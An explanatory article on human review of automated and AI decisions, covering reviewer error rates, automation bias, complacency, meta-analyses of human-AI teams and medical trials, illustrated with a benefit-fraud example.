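# Human oversight of automated decisions and why it erodes

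## What a human reviewer adds to an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person check a computer program's output, with the power to change it. Benefit offices, banks, hospitals, insurers and courts all do this in some form. The program may be a fixed rule or an AI model. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check the output, and an override is the reviewer's decision to replace it. Many automated decisions are lawful, or acceptable to the people they affect, only because there is a reviewer, so it matters a good deal what the reviewer actually changes.

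Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. A program finds that the figures on her form disagree with her old employer's payroll records and marks the claim as probable fraud. In one office, the mark is only advice, and a caseworker reads the file and decides. In another, the mark takes effect after ten days unless a caseworker objects. In a third, the program stops the payments and sends the letter without a caseworker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for the person's role. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and looking at overall results. A person over the loop may know that 3% of last month's claims were marked as fraud without ever seeing this woman's file.

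*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to flag people for fraud without a caseworker. The program sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never opened, and when no answer came, it began to take money out of their tax refunds and wages. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. These numbers don't come from an experiment, and the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the reviewers helped, even if 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that a person has approved. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

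### What reviewers are for

Lawmakers rarely specify what the human reviewer should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine possible roles, and the most obvious is catching plain mistakes, such as a payroll record that belongs to someone else with the same name. A related role is using facts that the program lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, even though the program has not malfunctioned, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it.

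Other roles have little to do with accuracy. A reviewer can hear the woman's side and give her reasons she can contest. A reviewer can also be answerable for the result, so that an identifiable person has to explain it and bear the consequences. Some lawmakers may want a person there just to slow the process down or to preserve a job. A reviewer who makes results slightly less accurate might still be worth having for these reasons, but the usual argument for review is that it catches errors.

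A human reviewer may not provide a real hearing or real accountability. A human name on a decision may make it look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are the real ones. The person held responsible may also have had little control over the decision. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had put it into manual mode, without knowing that this removed some of the safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, while nobody who had developed or installed the system faced any known consequences.

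### When review makes decisions more accurate

For the error-catching role, three rates settle the matter. Let *a* be the program's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the program's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. And let *f* be the wrongful override rate, the share of the program's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. A final decision can then be right in two ways. Either the program was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of cases, or the program was wrong and the reviewer fixed it, which adds (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

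joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, where *a* is the program's accuracy on its own, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy only if this difference is positive, meaning that the reviewer removes more errors than they add.

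Take a reviewer who catches half of the program's errors and spoils only 4% of its correct outputs. That sounds like a good reviewer. Here is what happens to 1,000 claims:

| Program's accuracy | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 of 200 | 32 of 800 | 86.8% |
| 95% | 25 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 93.7% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | about 40 of 990 | 95.5% |

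The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better program leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. This reviewer lowers accuracy once the program's own accuracy exceeds *c*/(*c* + *f*), or about 92.6%. To raise accuracy with the 99% program, a reviewer with the same catch rate would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, an equivalent test that is easier to apply in an office is whether more than half of the overrides are right. With the 80% program, 100 of the reviewer's 132 overrides are right, compared with 25 of 63 with the 95% program.

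The condition would have been easy to meet in Michigan. If 93% of accusations are wrong, even a reviewer who tossed a coin to decide which ones to dismiss would remove far more false accusations than true ones.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. Wrongly stopping the woman's benefit may leave her unable to pay rent, while wrongly paying a doubtful claim may cost the office a few hundred dollars. Crootof, Kaminski and Price add that the two kinds of error are linked, because a program that catches more true cases typically raises more false alarms. If the errors a reviewer catches do, on average, *h* times as much harm as the errors the reviewer adds, review reduces harm when (1 − *a*)*ch* > *af*. With the 95% program in the table, *h* has to exceed about 1.5. The reviewer who lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.7% could therefore still reduce harm if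 most of the errors caught are wrongly stopped benefits and most of the new ones are small overpayments. A reviewer could also raise accuracy but increase harm, by fixing many trivial errors and occasionally making a ruinous one.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Psychologists attribute much of reviewers' failure to catch wrong outputs to automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output over other evidence or to miss what the program fails to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people make both kinds of mistake, and that experts and teams are susceptible as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), however, note in the *International AI Safety Report* that its strength seems to vary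 with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and that making people think slowly and deliberately can counter anchoring on the first suggestion.

Errors that a program fails to flag matter a great deal when reviewers open only flagged files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food benefit program, SNAP. In the main version, an AI flags 80% of the detectable payment errors and people correct 80% of those, or 64% of all detectable errors. If the AI flags only 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target when people review only flagged cases, and 25 reach it when ordinary reviews of unflagged cases continue. A reviewer's failure on a flagged case does more lasting damage, because nobody looks at that case again. The rates are assumptions, so the simulation doesn't measure how good real reviewers are, but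 it does show why people still need to review some unflagged files.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject outputs that were right. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people a model's verdicts on whether someone was lying. The better of its two models was right 90% of the time, and the people who saw its verdicts were right 76% of the time. By the formula, they must have wrongly overridden more than 15% of its correct verdicts even if they caught none of its errors, and the rate was higher if they caught some. They did worse than the model despite being told its accuracy and confidence. Lie detection is a hard test because people are known to be bad at it, and a reviewer with real expertise should do better.

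In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers a few explanations for why people overrule programs that are better than they are. The person responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving every output doesn't feel like a contribution. People also underestimate how accurate programs are, even after seeing the statistics, and some will reject advice from a machine that they would take from a colleague.

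Reducing one kind of reviewer error tends to increase the other. Reviewers told to be more suspicious will probably catch more of the program's errors but also spoil more of its correct outputs, while telling them to trust the program lowers both rates. Anything that lets reviewers tell a right output from a wrong one helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts, using claims on which the AI had low confidence. The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, and they brought no overall gain. Showing people just the evidence, alongside search results, worked better. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly, and their accuracy on claims it had misjudged stayed about the same, at 64.0% compared with 61.5%.

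Advice from a program can make people better at their work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who never answered the claim. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by about five percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. These gains are relative to people working unaided, and a person with a program can do better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. Synergy, where the pair does better than either would alone, is a harder standard, and pooled experiments suggest that pairs often fall short of it when the program outperforms the person.

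### Why checking fades as errors become rare

The catch rate, treated so far as fixed, tends to fall in practice as the program improves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem among people who monitor automated process plants and aircraft. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators stop monitoring equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

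Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking the operator to judge whether the automatic system is doing the job well, when the plant installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgment was too weak to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept.

A claims reviewer is somewhat better off than someone watching a dial, because a file doesn't change while it is being read and reading is more active than watching. The half-hour limit therefore doesn't carry over directly, but the effect of a long good record probably does. Complacency means checking a program less than it needs because it has seemed reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it sets in when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a reviewer with forty more files to close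 by the evening. They also found that it affects experts and that simple practice does not cure it.

This sets up a feedback loop. The program makes few visible errors, so the reviewer checks less. A manager notices that the reviewer, a full-time employee, corrects only a handful of outputs a week, and assigns them more files. With less time for each file, the reviewer finds fewer errors, and the program looks more reliable.

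There is some evidence for the separate links in this cycle, though none of these sources traces the whole cycle in one office. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, cited reviewers' tight schedules and many cases when explaining why oversight of programs such as Gmail's spam protection can fail (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which deals with AI systems that ask a person for approval as they work, warns that review gets worse when the requests come too often or under time pressure. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing a labelling task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. An office that rewards people for the number of files they close gives them another reason not to override a decision.

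Automation also erodes the skill reviewers need. Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on what they had learned from running it by hand, experience their successors would not have. A caseworker who has never decided a claim from scratch may not recognize a wrong decision.

The loop is hard to spot from an office's own records, because the number of errors found depends on both the program and the reviewer. If reviewers correct five outputs in every thousand, the program could be 99% accurate with reviewers who catch half of its errors, or 95% accurate with reviewers who catch a tenth of them. The correction logs would look the same, although five errors per thousand get through in the first case and 45 in the second.

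If the loop runs long enough, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate both approach zero. Review then exists only on paper, with no real chance of changing the output, and joint accuracy is the same as the program's. An office that looks only at accuracy might welcome this, because with the 95% program, the conscientious reviewer in the table scored 93.7%, while a reviewer who signs everything unread would score 95%. But that reviewer would not phone the woman's old employer to ask why the payroll figures don't match.

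## Experiments that compare people, programs and the two together

To find out whether a reviewer helps, researchers have to measure how well people do a task alone, how well the program does it alone, and how well people do it when they decide after seeing the program's output. Without the program's score, researchers can learn whether the program makes people better (augmentation), but not whether the pair does better than either the person or the program alone (synergy). An office that wants to know what its reviewers add needs the program's score because it could let the program decide by itself.

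*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, programs alone and the two together. It pooled 370 effect sizes (separate comparisons). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the program's input, so most participants were in roughly a reviewer's position.

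The experiments scored people in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores typically spread:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the pairs − average score of the baseline) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples, usually just below 1. If *s* is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pairs scored about 2.3 points lower than the baseline.

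Pairs of a person and a program did clearly better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two had done better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). So on the measures these researchers chose, it would have been better on average to use only the stronger of the two. An office can do that only if it has tested both to find out which is stronger.

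### Who was better alone

The average combines gains and losses. People and the program together did better than people alone when people had outperformed the program (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the program alone when the program had been the better of the two (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows the split neatly, because the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the program's accuracy the same and changed only the task:

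| Task | Program alone | People alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula for joint accuracy gives some idea of how the participants handled the program's outputs. On the hotel reviews, they lost four percentage points more by overriding correct outputs than they gained by catching errors. If they caught half of the errors, for instance, they must have wrongly overridden about 24% of the correct outputs. On the birds, they had a net gain of 17 points. Since the program was wrong on only 27% of the pictures, they must have caught at least 63% of its errors.

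Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the program. Malone says the same in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This hypothesis fits Bainbridge's worry about asking the weaker judge to supervise the stronger one, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it directly.

The type of task also mattered. When participants chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether a claim is fraudulent, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, the confidence interval includes zero. Showing people the program's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

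The figure of −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for any particular office. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation between the results, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the rest. Many of the experiments scored people on overall accuracy, which, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, can hide the value of a reviewer who prevents a few very serious mistakes. Publication bias is a smaller worry, since researchers and journals would presumably prefer to report that people and AI work well together.

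### The same comparison with generative AI

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate current AI models, so the effect sizes may not describe today's systems. A new meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, partly addresses this. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and hardly any of its studies overlap with those in their earlier one. The results as of October 26, 2026 cover 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

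| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes that include the program alone | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same. People do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The intervals for synergy overlap a lot, so the table doesn't show that collaboration has got worse.

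The estimate of −0.35 is based on much less data than a reader would expect from the headline numbers, because in more than nine out of ten comparisons the experimenters never measured the AI alone. The remaining 171 effect sizes come from 54 experiments, and when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outliers, the estimate shrank to −0.20. Variation between studies was again very high, at about 94% by the same measure. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review takes months, many of the experiments probably tested models that people had stopped using by October 2026.

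AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, so they can update the analysis as new work comes out. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI model from another company audit further samples. The audit found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it covered. The model's judgments differed from 17% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, in cases where it couldn't access the full text. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

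For anyone designing a review process, the most useful result is that pairs did better, relative to both people alone and the better partner, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In a benefit office, the program might compare the claim with payroll records, while the caseworker phones the employer to find out whether a mismatch has an innocent explanation. The caseworker would then be adding information, whereas an ordinary reviewer only gives a second opinion on the program's verdict. The link between dividing the work and better results is still only a correlation. Vaccaro and colleagues ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the question.

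### Did the participants have a fair chance?

The main reply to the 2024 result is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the program is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind that result. The typical participant did 30 trials in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

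Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. The difference was modest overall, but much larger where the program also explained its outputs:

| Explanations from the program | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A plausible reason for this is that feedback helps people judge the program's explanations. Suppose a program flags a claim and gives as its reason that the claimant changed address twice. A caseworker who never learns how such cases turn out may find that persuasive, but can start to discount it after learning that most of these claimants had simply moved in with relatives. Feedback made no clear difference where the program gave no explanations.

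The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The positive estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so synergy may be absent even with feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback could have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that showing cause and effect will require experiments that vary feedback directly.

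The older experiments gave participants no feedback, which makes them a poor test of what a person and a program could achieve together. But they may be a fairly good imitation of an office that never tells reviewers how their cases ended. A caseworker who wrongly approves a fraud finding will usually hear about it only if the claimant appeals, which many don't, and one who wrongly dismisses a finding may never hear about it.

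Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a related objection to studies that report bias in people's decisions. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, they argue that an experiment can show bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information the experimenters provided. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely hasn't made a mistake, even if the day stays dry.

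Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a program that predicts delays. The experimenters say the program is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose the program correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a warning is right 80% of the time and people should heed it. If only one in ten is late, 100 flights produce 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a warning is right only 31% of the time and people should usually ignore it. Two participants who guess differently about how common delays are could therefore respond differently to the same warning and both be reasonable.

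Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

This objection weakens the explanations for the scores more than the scores themselves. If a program gets 73% and the pair gets 69%, the pair did four points worse whatever the cause. But that may be because nobody told the participants what they needed to know, and an office could fix that with better instructions. Some evidence suggests that instructions aren't enough. In the lie-detection study, people knew the program's accuracy and its confidence in each verdict and still did much worse than the program.

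### When the program is good, do people stop trying?

For a 2022 experiment described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour at their normal rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The recruiters first learned how accurate their program was and practiced with feedback. Each then went through 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known.

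Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a program that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or practically perfect, or no program at all. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which they assessed with the program's help, and the remaining 32 counted.

| Program | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
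| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is based on the idea that a better program gives people less reason to work. In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer values a correct decision at 1 and can find the truth through effort, which the reviewer values at −*C*. Accepting the output of a program that is right with probability *q* is worth *q*, and checking is worth 1 − *C*, so the reviewer checks only if *q* < 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the reviewer checks a program that is 85% accurate and ends up right every time. If the program is 92% accurate, the reviewer accepts its output without checking, and the final decisions are right 92% of the time, which is less often than with the less accurate program.

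The results only partly fit this. The recruiters with the weaker program spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, but they didn't click on significantly more of the candidate's information. The one-point difference in accuracy between these groups could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker program did better, but the difference was only borderline significant.

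In the model, Dell'Acqua also assumed for simplicity that a person who makes an effort always finds the truth, but the recruiters were only 72.3% accurate when they worked alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers, that recruiters with the 85% accurate program deferred to it too little. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. They were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have wrongly overridden at least an eighth of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the nearly perfect program rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and almost every rejection was a mistake.

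Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate. The wording of their instructions differed in several small ways, including that the better program was said to perform "very well" and the weaker one "well", so it's hard to say what the recruiters were reacting to. The drop in effort is better supported than the claim that a worse program produces better decisions.

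*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same drop in effort in a fact-checking experiment, but the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of better advice. Participants put less work into a claim when the AI was confident about it, but they were still more accurate when they saw the AI's full assessment than when they saw no AI assessment.

The bigger problem was that people relied too little on the AI's confident assessments. If an AI's probabilities are reliable, anyone who accepts the claims it rates as 95% likely to be true will be right 95% of the time. Participants who saw such confident assessments were right significantly less often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants trusting their own judgment too much, since participants gave the AI's assessment about the right weight. This differs from the usual explanation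 that people underestimate programs.

The best arrangement in this experiment was to let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain claims added almost nothing to their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would still get some of the claims, but far fewer, and the result would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

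An office may not be able to copy this arrangement if the law requires a person to make every decision. The arrangement also depends on the AI's confidence being reliable, because nobody would review the cases where it was confident but wrong.

### What a chance to adjust changes

People may want a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people want one and whether accuracy improves, with 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich. The participants used short profiles to predict how American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. For each batch of profiles, they chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and the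 other could adjust it first.

Being able to change the model's estimate raised the share of choices in the model's favor from 66% to 73%. People who could adjust the estimate were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust it (*p* = 0.04).

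Participants changed 63% of the estimates, even though the computer had already filled in the recommended number and they could have simply accepted it. But they adjusted 60% of the estimates that were furthest off, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did adjust a very bad estimate, they moved it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

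That conclusion is a little harsh, because the participants saw the same facts as the model and got no feedback. If a student with an unpromising profile were brilliant at mathematics, the model's estimate would be badly wrong, but a person couldn't tell that from the profile either. The experiment is a good test of a reviewer who rereads the program's inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about one who can phone the student's teacher. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the monitor's expertise and the program's reliability.

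People were more confident when they could change the program's predictions, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. This is awkward for anyone who uses human review to make a program acceptable.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a year in an office

Experiments have two big advantages over an office's own records. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors a reviewer misses as well as those the reviewer corrects. They can also assign people to different programs at random, so a difference between groups is unlikely to arise because stronger reviewers got easier cases. When people in an experiment override a good program and make its decisions worse, that is strong evidence that human review doesn't always improve decisions.

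It is harder to say how often this happens in paid work. The programs used in experiments make many mistakes, partly because researchers need mistakes to study. A participant who does 30 trials with a program that is 73% accurate will see about eight errors. If the program were 99% accurate, most participants would finish 30 trials without seeing one. A claims reviewer might use the same program for months, so short experiments probably understate how much checking fades when errors are rare. Many participants also earn a bonus for accuracy, whereas an employer may reward speed.

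Other differences favor real reviewers, who may have advantages that the students in Zurich lacked. Professionals may know far more than students or online workers, and trials with doctors test the effect of that knowledge more directly. Professionals may also have facts that the program lacks, and can sometimes take a day to find out more.

Officials in real offices can follow a program more often than people in experiments do. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, and then either confirm its assessment or change it. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that someone will reoffend are right. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters followed even a nearly perfect program only about 85% of the time.

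The agreement rate alone isn't enough to conclude that the officials have stopped checking. If RisCanvi predicted reoffending for only 4% of prisoners, about 3.3% of its outputs would be false alarms, and officials who changed 3.2% of its outputs could have corrected nearly all of them. If it predicted reoffending for 30%, about 25% of its outputs would be false alarms, and the officials would have left most of them unchanged.

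## Doctors working with an AI's suggestion

Medical trials test whether an expert can tell a program's good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions.

For each question, the doctor first picked an answer alone. The doctor then saw the answer from CORA, a program in which a language model searches treatment guidelines and a textbook before it answers, along with the passages CORA cited. After marking whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the doctor kept or changed the original answer. The researchers never told the doctors which answers were right, and the invitation didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

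The doctors were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% of the time after seeing CORA's answer. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Only one of the 46 doctors did worse with CORA.

The doctors still did worse than the program. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and doctors who accepted every suggestion would have got 36 more answers right. The counts also give the two rates in the formula for joint accuracy. When CORA was wrong, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, a catch rate of 34%. When CORA was right, they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 cases, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. Reviewers with these rates improve a program only if it is right less than about 76% of the time.

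The doctors caught 31 of CORA's errors, all on questions they had already answered correctly by themselves. In the other 44 cases where CORA was wrong, the doctor had been wrong too, and the final answer was still wrong. So reading the sources never led a doctor to the right answer when both the doctor and CORA had been wrong.

### What a citation does to a doctor's judgment

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well the doctors chose between their own answer and CORA's. Relative AI reliance is how often the doctors switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. A doctor who always chose correctly would score 100% on both.

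| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Doctor judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The bottom row suggests that the doctors used some judgment, since doctors who accepted every suggestion would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. But a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was very persuasive. There was one in 15 of the 17 cases where a doctor gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one.

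A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that answers the question. Suppose a doctor correctly chooses one cream for a rash, but CORA recommends another and cites a guideline that discusses the second cream at length. The citation makes the recommendation look well founded, even though the guideline doesn't compare the two creams. Chanda and colleagues suggest that programs should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

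These figures make citations look more harmful than they were. In 219 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. When the doctor found a supporting passage, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). When the doctor found none, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 (67%). The doctors would have done better by switching to CORA's answer every time. They resisted 92% of its unsupported wrong answers because they rarely switched when they found no supporting passage. As a result, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33.

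It is also uncertain whether the citations caused the doctors to switch. The doctors rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources generously. The experiment had no group that saw answers without citations, and the most striking figures come from only 48 decisions. Still, other research makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a study in which explanations that contained errors still made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

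### Wrong suggestions and missed findings

Radiologists were making similar mistakes before language models came into use. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists categorized 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

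The researchers made up the suggestions in this experiment instead of using an AI, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of the systems hospitals use. If the drop of 37 points among the most experienced readers held at any error rate, a program that was wrong 30% of the time would lead them to misrate about 11 more mammograms per hundred, and one that was wrong 1% of the time about 0.4 more. The drop might be larger with the more accurate program, because readers who hardly ever see an error have more reason to trust it. So the experiment shows that expert readers can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

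*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment on brain scans in which experience gave more protection. When an AI program marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the program. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with and without it. Training in how AI works may be less effective than experience in the task itself. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors in which wrong suggestions from a language model reduced accuracy, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because they had all taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

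A program can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But a drop this large matters a great deal if the reviewer is meant to catch what the program misses.

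Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin played the patient and a researcher played the nurse. After choosing a dose, each doctor saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI and decided whether to stop it. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion.

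They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. In intensive care, a needless stop should count for less than a missed unsafe dose, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose will often choose another safe one, while an unsafe dose may kill the patient. If the two errors counted equally, review at these rates would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 74% of the program's recommendations were safe. But even with a program that is right 99% of the time, review would reduce harm if the average unsafe dose did more than about 35 times as much damage as the average needless stop.

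Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. Sánchez hypothesizes that how much an AI helps depends on how easily the doctor can check its output. A radiologist can look again at a spot that a program has marked, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. An extreme dose is also easy to check, while a citation that only seems to support an answer makes a check look complete when it isn't.

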